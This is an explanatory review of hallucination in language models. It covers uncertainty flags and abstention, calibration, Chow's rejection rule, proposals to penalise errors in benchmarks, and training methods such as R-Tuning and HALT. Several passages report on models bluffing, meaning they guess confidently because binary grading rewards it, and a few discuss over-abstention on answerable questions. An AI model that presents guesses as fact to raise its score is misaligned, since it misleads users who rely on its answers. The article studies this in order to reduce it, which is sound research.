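# Abstaining and flagging uncertainty as defences against hallucination in language models

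## Answering, flagging and abstaining

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. They sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts. These falsehoods are commonly called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements generated by language models. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their colleagues, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek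 answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know.

Newer models hallucinate less, and a model with web search can look up many facts. But some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, will remain unavailable, and a model will often have a candidate answer that it cannot verify. It can then withhold the answer or give it with a warning.

Writers disagree about whether a falsehood with a warning still counts as a hallucination. Many count every factual error, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, count only confident errors, which are those stated without appropriate qualification. By their definition, "I think she died in 1902" is not a hallucination even if the date is wrong, because the model has labelled it as a guess. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing the two defences,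 so "hallucination" here means a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.

### Four responses to a doubtful claim

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Elin Strand, an invented botanist, and the model could include five claims. It assigns a probability of 98% to the claim that she was a botanist, 92% to her growing up in Bergen and 85% to her studying in Copenhagen. It is much less sure that her first book came out in 1874 (55%) or that she died in 1902 (30%). In this example, only the year of death is wrong. The model can handle the two doubtful claims in four ways.

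| Response | What the user reads | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | Elin Strand was a botanist. She grew up in Bergen, studied in Copenhagen, published her first book in 1874 and died in 1902. | One hallucination |
| Flag | Elin Strand was a botanist. She grew up in Bergen and studied in Copenhagen. I think her first book came out in 1874. She may have died in 1902, but I am not sure. | A needless doubt about the book; a wrong date still on the page |
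| Leave out | Elin Strand was a botanist. She grew up in Bergen and studied in Copenhagen. | The correct date of the book |
| Decline | I don't know enough about Elin Strand to describe her life. | All four true claims |

An uncertainty flag expresses doubt about a claim that the model still states, either in words ("I think") or as a number ("55%"). Abstention is declining the whole question for lack of knowledge. Partial abstention is giving the supported claims and omitting the rest. If the model shortens a biography this way, the user can't tell from the text that a date is missing unless the model says so. A single answer can also combine these responses, for example by flagging a claim about the person's book and leaving out their death.

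### What counts as abstaining

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) draw these lines differently in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention. They define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, but treat it as a spectrum. They give each response a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means the system returns its answer, 1 means it abstains fully, and anything between is partial abstention. Expressing uncertainty and offering conflicting conclusions both fall on this spectrum. Their example of partial abstention is a reply in which the system first says it can't answer, then supposes what the answer might be.

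The survey also lists five ways a model can word an abstention: it can say that it cannot assist, dispute the question, give several perspectives without choosing one, answer cautiously with a disclaimer about risk, or decline for lack of knowledge or certainty. Only the last is the kind of abstention that matters for hallucination. Partial abstention, as the survey calls it, is closer to a flag. Merging the two would hide the difference that the biography shows, which is that readers still see a doubtful claim if it is flagged but not if it is omitted.

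The reasons for abstaining vary as much as the wording. Wen and colleagues sort them by whether the trouble lies in the query, in the model's knowledge or in human values:

- A query may have no good answer for anyone. "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" is one of their examples, and "What causes the symptoms?" is another, because it leaves out which symptoms.
- A model may lack knowledge that other people and other models have. The survey's example asks for the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German director about whom a model may have seen little text.
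- An answer may do harm, or the question may treat the model as a person, as in "Can you promise to keep my secrets?"

A refusal to help with a crime therefore does not show whether the model has learned the answer. Questions that nobody could answer are more similar to questions about facts a model lacks, but a model can learn to spot many of them from their form, such as a future date in a question about 2050. The form of a question about Schlingensief's occupation does not show whether a particular model has learned the fact. The right response depends on the model, and it changes when a developer trains a new one on more text. Wen and colleagues make the related point that a model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable or conflicts with human values. A high score on a test of safety refusals or unanswerable questions is thus weak evidence that a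 model will abstain when asked for a birthday it has not learned.

### Calibration and discrimination

Choosing among the four responses requires an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true. Researchers get this estimate by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probabilities it computes for its own words, or asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. Estimates from all these methods have two qualities that are easy to confuse.

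Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. Kalai and colleagues take their account of it from A. P. Dawid's 1982 work and explain it with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

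A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Because every answer has the same score, the AUROC is 0.5, and any cut-off would either let every answer through or block them all. Flags would be no more useful, because every answer would carry the same one.

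Another model might also get 60 of 100 questions right, but give 83% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 50 are right, and 25% to the other 40, of which 10 are right. This model is also calibrated. There are 2,400 ways to pair one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,500 of those pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 100, and the two tie in 800. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 1,900/2,400, or 0.79. This is a typical result, since Yona and colleagues find that published results on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

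A model can also rank its answers perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example if it attaches 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its developers can fix this fairly easily by testing it on questions with known answers and relabelling 98% as something close to zero. Relabelling cannot help a model that attaches 60% to every answer, because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

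A low calibration error does not show that a model rarely hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that assigns 0% confidence to every answer has no calibration error if every answer is wrong. If every answer is right, its calibration error is the largest possible.

### Chow's rule

Whether a 70% chance of being right is enough to justify answering depends on how much worse an error is than abstaining. C. K. Chow worked out the exact relation in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns.

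Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let an error cost L points. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0 for certain, so answering pays only when p − L(1 − p) is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. If errors cost nothing, t is 0 and a guess never does worse than silence. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues note that the rule can also run the other way round: give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention, and the incentives are the same. A test-taker who earns three quarters of a point for leaving a blank should answer only when more than 75% sure. (Kalai and colleagues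 propose printing such terms in the test question itself, which they call an open rubric.)

The literature on machine classification usually states the rule in terms of costs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) assigns a cost of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and c to a rejection. The best classifier then rejects whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general theorem. For any measure of loss, the best policy is to reject when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. The proof is short because the total loss is an average over cases, so the best policy makes the better choice in each case.

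*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) derives two implications for a model that follows the rule. As the threshold rises, the model's coverage (the share of questions it answers) cannot rise, and the model cannot answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. Both hold as long as the threshold itself does not change the model's beliefs, and a tester can check both without seeing inside the model.

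If each claim in the Elin Strand biography is scored separately, a penalty of 3 means the model should keep the three claims above 75% and drop the two dates. At a penalty of 1, it should also keep the book's date. If one wrong claim spoils the whole biography, the model should decline the request at any penalty above roughly 0.15, because the chance that all five claims are true is about 13%, assuming they are independent. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as one answer before the rule can be applied.

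Chow's rule also assumes that the probability is known, but a language model has only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. An overconfident model that follows the rule exactly will still answer too often.

### One hundred questions

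Abstention reduces hallucinations but also loses some right answers. Suppose a model that must answer all 100 questions gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it instead abstains on its 40 least confident answers, of which 10 were right and 30 wrong, it gives 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Losing the 10 right answers is over-abstention, and it lowers accuracy over all the questions from 60% to 50%. Accuracy on the questions the model answers rises from 60% to 83%, and hallucinations fall from 40 to 10.

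Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty.

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it withholds 40 | Score if it withholds all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −40 | 0 |

The model should guess on the forty if the penalty is below one third and abstain if it is above. At one third, the threshold is 25%, which equals the share of the forty answers that are right. At a penalty of 9, the threshold rises to 90%. Only 83% of the sixty confident answers are right, so even they lose points overall, and a model that can't tell which of them are most likely to be right would score higher by abstaining on all sixty.

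Real models differ in much the same way. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model's accuracy was two points lower, but it made about a third as many errors. Of the questions it answered, it got 46% right, against 24% for o4-mini.

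Over-abstention can be counted in more than one way. One measure that Wen and colleagues collect counts every abstention on a question that the model was supposed to answer. If the test's makers label all 100 questions in the example as answerable, that measure puts over-abstention at 40%, although abstaining was better than answering for 30 of the 40. Counting only the withheld answers that would have been right gives 10, but a tester has to make the model answer anyway to find them.

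Suppose instead that the model answers every question and flags the forty it would have abstained on. It then gives all 60 right answers, 10 of them with a needless flag, and all 40 wrong ones, 30 with a flag and 10 without. Hallucinations, in the sense of falsehoods presented as fact, fall from 40 to 10, as they do under abstention, so counting them cannot show which approach is better.

The choice between flagging and abstaining depends on what readers do with flags. A reader who looks up every flagged answer has to do forty searches, but keeps all 60 right answers and is left with only the 10 unflagged errors. A reader who skips flagged answers gets the same result as if the model had abstained. A reader who ignores the flags accepts all 40 errors. Plenty of people presumably fall in between and use some flagged answers without checking them. Each of these answers has a one in four chance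 of being right, so using it does more harm than good on average once the harm from an error exceeds a third of the benefit from a right answer. Abstaining is therefore safer for these readers at all but the lowest stakes. Kalai and colleagues likewise say that in many applications it may be better to withhold a low-confidence answer than to show it, particularly to users who disregard the warning.

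## The case for changing how models are scored

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because their training and tests reward it, and that the most useful remedy is to score the tests differently. OpenAI first released their paper in September 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining, the first stage of making a chatbot, in which a base model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust that model to be more helpful and accurate, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how the field grades its models.

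### Why pretraining produces errors

A model that imitates text will repeat the mistakes in it, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce errors even if every training example is true. Their proof shows that generating valid text is at least as hard as classifying plausible statements as valid or false. If a model cannot tell a person's true birthday from 364 false ones, it can avoid stating a false one only by guessing correctly or not answering.

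To make this exact, the OpenAI paper divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. It then imagines a classification test in which half the items come from the training text, and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It computes a probability for each statement, and the rule is to label a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the model's score on the test to the share of errors in the text it generates:

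error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, in a sense explained below. When both are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely, so each one has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that weight. Each false statement the classifier accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

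The classifier can also reject valid statements. Suppose the statements it rejects make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model will also give about 30% of its probability to rejected statements as a group. The valid ones can account for very little of that, since they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore go to false statements, which is again about twice the share of the test that the classifier wrongly rejects.

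For a single birthday, the theorem's lower bound is very close to the actual error rate. If a model has never seen a person's date of birth, the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. By the theorem, the model's error rate is then at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

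The result depends on a weaker kind of calibration than the match between confidence and accuracy described earlier. Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to close this gap because its usual objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the statements above the cut-off too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training pushes the model towards that correction. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so, which fits this account.

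### Facts that appear only once

The theorem gives a usable number for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. Birthdays are the standard example. A model will rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the training data, but many people's birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never.

Suppose that out of every 100 statements about birthdays in the training text, 80 give Einstein's and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different person. The singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, is 20%. Alan Turing showed that this share is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be something new. About 20% of further questions, drawn in the same way as the training text, will therefore be about people whose birthdays the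 model has never seen. A calibrated base model will still give a date as often as the training text would, and the date will nearly always be wrong. It should thus make errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. (The facts that appear once are a way of counting the facts that are missing. The model may well remember the former.)

"About" covers some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%, the OpenAI paper proves,

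error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, m is 364, and 2/m is about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the term in N takes off another 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18% in a perfectly calibrated model. With one million examples it takes off almost 12 points, and the guarantee drops to 8%. The bound is close to the best possible for large N. A program that memorises every fact it sees, and otherwise guesses at random as often as the training text would answer, is calibrated and has an error rate of roughly the singleton rate.

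Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier form of this result, which Kalai and Vempala had published in 2024. They trained simple models, which choose each word by looking only at the one before, on 10,000 film facts made up of details such as an actor, a title and a director. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in nearly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This rise is half as steep as it would be under perfect calibration, because miscalibration grew along with that share, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration when it calculates the minimum hallucination rate.

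Miao and Kearns then made some models badly calibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small language model from 2019, on invented biographies in which 28% of the facts appeared only once. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, and the model's recall of facts when prompted hardly changed. This fits Kalai and Vempala's theory that a model's error rate can fall below the share of facts that appear once only if the model is miscalibrated. The technique was less dependable on two GPT-2 models. Repeating examples late in training made them hallucinate more, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. The results support a general tendency, but the models are too small and old to give much indication of the size of the effect in a current chatbot. The evidence is also not fully independent, because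 Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.

Models can also make errors when they aren't missing any facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although its training text presumably contains enough information to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counts one. The classification theorem covers such failures too, since a model that is bad at counting will also be bad at recognising a correct count. A better model can fix these errors, but reasoning cannot supply a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday.

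### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to hallucinate, though some writers have concluded the opposite from results like these. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It never hallucinates because it answers only what it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

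The theorem allows for such a program because the program is not calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than people write it in ordinary text, so it imitates that text poorly and δ is large. A base model cannot do this without failing at its pretraining task. A finished chatbot no longer has that task, and developers can use post-training to move it as far from its training text as they like. It can also stay calibrated in the ordinary sense, because a model can decline most questions and still have the right degree of confidence in each possible answer.

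A model does not need to be very capable to abstain well. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, yet hallucinations persist after it, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to grading. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for an error is zero, so the threshold for answering is also zero. Whatever a model's estimates are, abstaining never gives the best expected score, because some answer has at least a small chance of being right.

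A guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. A test that scores only accuracy would still rank it above an otherwise identical model that answered "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess is strongest on multiple-choice tests, where even a model that knows nothing gains by picking at random. When a model has to write its own answer, guessing helps only if it has some idea of what the answer might be.

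Web search lets a model look up some of the facts it lacks, but it does not change the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting failure.

OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show how much the models' ranking depends on how answers are scored. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. The table shows how many points per 100 questions each model would have earned for the same answers if errors were penalised.

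| Error penalty (L) | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The older model leads only if errors carry almost no penalty. Deducting one twentieth of a point per error is enough to put the newer model ahead. The newer model still guesses too much by this measure, because with a penalty of one point per error it would have scored slightly higher by declining every question.

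Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests for the 2025 OpenAI paper to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Eight came from two well-known leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix bugs in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests that AI companies often cite when they release a model.

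The exception was WildBench, in which one language model grades another's replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, an honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply containing hallucinations, because the instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

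Ten tests from mid-2025 are a small sample, and not all of them are about facts. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and it is hard to see what a model would gain by declining. HELM also includes tests outside its main leaderboard that reward "I don't know", such as one that describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. Still, the survey supports the argument's main claim, that developers compete mainly on scores that treat an error and an abstention alike.

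Kalai and colleagues do not think another hallucination test would be enough, because a model that learns to abstain loses points on almost every other test its developer reports. One dedicated test can correct a habit such as beginning too many replies with "Certainly", since dropping the word does not lower the model's scores on other tests.

### Printing the penalty in the question

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes keeping the existing tests but stating in each question how errors and abstentions will be scored. For example, a question might instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A test can also set the threshold to zero and ask for a best guess.

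Penalising errors is an old idea, used in India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, in earlier versions of the American SAT, and by researchers who study hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the usual practice in AI by putting the penalties into the main tests, such as SWE-bench, instead of specialised ones, and by telling the model what the penalty is.

Developers can agree on a penalty for wrong answers more easily if the question states it. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model will do better under a small one and a cautious model under a large one, and developers will argue over which penalty is right. If it is stated, one model can adapt to each penalty and score best under all of them. The exact penalty then matters less, and testers could even choose it at random. They can also compare a model's correct answers and errors under different penalties to see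 whether it becomes more careful as the penalty rises. The OpenAI paper calls this behavioural calibration. Its advantage is that the model never has to state its confidence as a percentage.

Adapting an existing test takes little work. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adapted GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA by adding "I don't know" as a fifth option on the multiple-choice tests and describing the scoring in the prompt. It then tested 11 frontier models. Its harshest example deducted 100 points for an error, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure.

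### The experiment on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether an open rubric would change a developer's decisions. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models, with and without a simple hallucination mitigation that compares two answers to the same question and abstains if they disagree.

The mitigation reduced one model's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who wanted to rank higher on a leaderboard would have dropped it. But under an open rubric with a penalty of 1, the mitigation raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

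If the model gave the same answers under both rubrics, these figures imply that the mitigation cut errors from 25% of the questions to 6% and raised abstentions from 4% to 33%. It removed 19 wrong answers for every 10 correct ones it withheld, which is a net benefit if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Without the mitigation, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The rubric shown to the models stated the penalty for an error, so stating it is clearly not enough to make today's models careful. Kalai and colleagues can reply that nobody has yet trained these models on tests of this kind. Their experiment shows that the scoring rule determines whether a method for reducing hallucinations looks like progress, but not that developers would build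 better models if the rule changed. It also covers only short answers, which are easy to compare with each other.

### Objections

Chatbot users almost never say how sure they want the model to be, so a model that has learned to respect stated thresholds might be careful in tests but still guess in conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, but they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. An explicit threshold, even an arbitrary one, at least makes the grading objective. A company could also state a threshold in the system message, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user writes anything, and set it higher for medical advice than for trivia questions. That would answer much of the objection, but someone would still have to choose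 a default for ordinary conversation, and the proposal doesn't explain how.

Sorting every response into correct, wrong or abstaining is also crude. The scheme has no category for "sometime in autumn" as an answer to a question about a birthday, or for a date that the model marks as doubtful. It treats a small slip like a dangerous falsehood, and a biography with one wrong date like one that is wrong throughout. Kalai and colleagues concede all this in the OpenAI paper and call their own scheme a "false trichotomy". They defend it as an improvement on the false dichotomy of right and wrong, which does not even allow for "I don't know". That defence is fair when the comparison is with current tests, but weaker when it is with a test that also gives credit for well-placed flags. Learning to hedge would not improve a model's score under an open rubric, since a hedged error presumably loses as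 many points as a confident one.

Some false answers repeat common human misconceptions that the model learned from its training text, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Better scoring can only discourage errors that the model has some reason to doubt. A model that is 95% confident in a misconception will state it at any threshold below 95%, so a penalty of 9 will not stop it. Kalai and colleagues list such cases under "garbage in, garbage out", and note that other kinds of post-training already reduce them.

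Penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the tests themselves. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a grader that looks for an exact match will reject a valid answer if it is missing from the list of accepted ones. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and in 57% of those on virology. If each flawed MMLU question caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would score 94% under ordinary grading but only 35% with a penalty of 9. Test makers would have to correct their answer keys before using high penalties.

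It is also uncertain how much the leaderboards contribute to hallucination. The proof about right-or-wrong grading shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how far developers train their models to do that. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* places the incentive earlier, in training itself, where a correct guess earns a reward and a wrong one carries no penalty. On that account, a model starts out guessing all the time, and companies reduce the guessing in post-training until they find the rate acceptable. gpt-5-thinking-mini supports this view, because OpenAI taught it to decline half of the questions in SimpleQA while the main leaderboards still gave no credit for doing so.

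Leaderboards have changed little since. Some newer tests penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, for example, deducts a point for each wrong answer. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, finds that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, which it describes as the tests that dominate leaderboards, still give no credit for abstaining. The best models now answer nearly every question correctly on several of these older tests, so they gain little by guessing. The incentive to guess is stronger on hard tests, where models are unsure of many more answers.

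Developers can reward abstention in their own training without waiting for leaderboards to change, if they are willing to rank a few points below competitors whose models still guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that gave models a reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Changing the size of that reward shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination. A moderate reward cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports Kalai and colleagues' premise that models guess when guessing is rewarded.

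## The case for training models to withhold what they do not know

After pretraining, developers can also teach a model to abstain. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on example responses that answer some questions and decline others. Or they can use reinforcement learning, where the model tries each question and scores better for abstaining than for making an error. With both methods, the training has to reflect what that particular model knows.

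### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. The main version of the method then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. A variant replaced the correct answer with a refusal wherever the model had been wrong, and later researchers usually mean this variant when they refer to R-Tuning.

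This kind of training makes models decline many questions they could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that it lowered a model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, from 45% to 29%. One reason they give is that similar questions get opposite labels. If a model knows the capital of Chad but not of Niger, learning to decline the question about Niger can make it decline the one about Chad.

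The second reason is that the labels record what the model could answer before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes that. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions that it already answered reliably, then looked at the multiple-choice questions where it had given the right answer a probability below 50%. That probability rose on 69% of them. Some of the "I don't know" labels were probably out of date, although a rise does not mean that the model now knew the answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore do a trial run of fine-tuning and drop these labels wherever the model improves.

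### Removing the false parts of an answer

Declining a whole question wastes whatever the model does know about it. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, instead train a model to leave out only the parts it would get wrong. Their method has five steps:

1. The pretrained model sees four examples of answered prompts and writes its own response to a new one.
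2. Software splits the response into fragments, such as single facts in a biography, steps in a mathematical solution or lines of code.
3. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against a reference, such as the person's Wikipedia article.
4. In a biography, HALT deletes each false statement. In a solution where each step depends on the last, it deletes everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here".
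5. The developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on the shortened responses.

Training therefore teaches the model to state only what it could already produce. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it makes it hallucinate more.

An adjustable threshold, α, sets how cautious the model becomes. HALT samples five responses to each prompt, ranks them by the share of fragments that are correct, and uses α to choose one. When α is low, HALT chooses a poor response, which has fewer fragments left after the incorrect ones are deleted, so the model learns to say less. Franzmeyer and colleagues show the effect on a biography of Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint.

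| Threshold | Facts left in the training response |
|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | He died on 11 December 493 |
| α = 0.6 | He was born around 409, died on 11 December 493 and was a Christian saint |
| α = 0.8 | The same three facts, and the Eastern Orthodox Church commemorates him on 11 December |

HALT labels a fragment by whether it is true, not by how confident the model was. In the Elin Strand biography, HALT would delete the wrong year of death but keep the book's date, which was correct even though the model was only 55% sure of it. Lucky guesses like this can teach the model to state facts it is unsure of. Choosing a worse response partly corrects for this, because fewer of its guesses will be lucky.

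Franzmeyer and colleagues trained one Llama 3 70B model, at the most cautious setting, on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and coding. On average, 87% of the fragments it produced were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its responses contained only 25% of the fragments needed for a full answer, which was 53% of the level after ordinary fine-tuning.

Based on these averages, if a full answer has 100 fragments, ordinary fine-tuning gives roughly 47 correct fragments and 45 wrong ones, while HALT gives roughly 25 correct and 4 wrong. HALT removes 41 errors but also loses 22 correct fragments, so it is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct fragment does good.

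The benefit varied by model and domain. Franzmeyer and colleagues combine correctness and completeness in an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. With less cautious settings, HALT raised Llama 3 70B's score on biographies from 0.26 to 0.33 but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 0.15 to 0.09. Only 6% of the statements in Gemma's original biographies were correct, so HALT had few correct statements to keep.

HALT's partial abstention did much better than training Llama 3 70B to either answer in full or decline. On coding, HALT scored 0.41 and the all-or-nothing method 0.19, though ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.44. A partial program is also less useful than a partial biography. Excluding ties, a language model judge preferred HALT's responses to the original Llama model's in 66% of the biographies but in only 42–45% of cases in the other three domains.

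HALT can also mark doubtful fragments as "Uncertain" instead of deleting them. In tests on mathematics, medicine and coding, the unmarked fragments were about as accurate as HALT's shortened responses, and the full responses were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. A developer can therefore use the same labels to train either abstention or flagging.

### Training without correct answers

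R-Tuning and HALT need a correct answer or a reference text for every training question. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use only the probabilities the model computes for its own answers.

Asaria and colleagues score each of the model's answers to the training questions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. An answer with two tokens at 90% and 40% gets the same score as one with both at 60%, because both pairs multiply to 36%. Without checking which answers are right, they replace the lowest-scoring ones with "I'm not sure", keep the rest, and fine-tune the model on the result.

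The score distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86 on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Asaria and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning-style labels on 700 factual questions, at about the same coverage, and found no statistically detectable difference on any of the models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got 45% of the questions wrong before this training. Of the answers it still gave afterward, 16% were wrong with the new method and 15% with labels. A small difference could still exist, since each method had only one training run per model.

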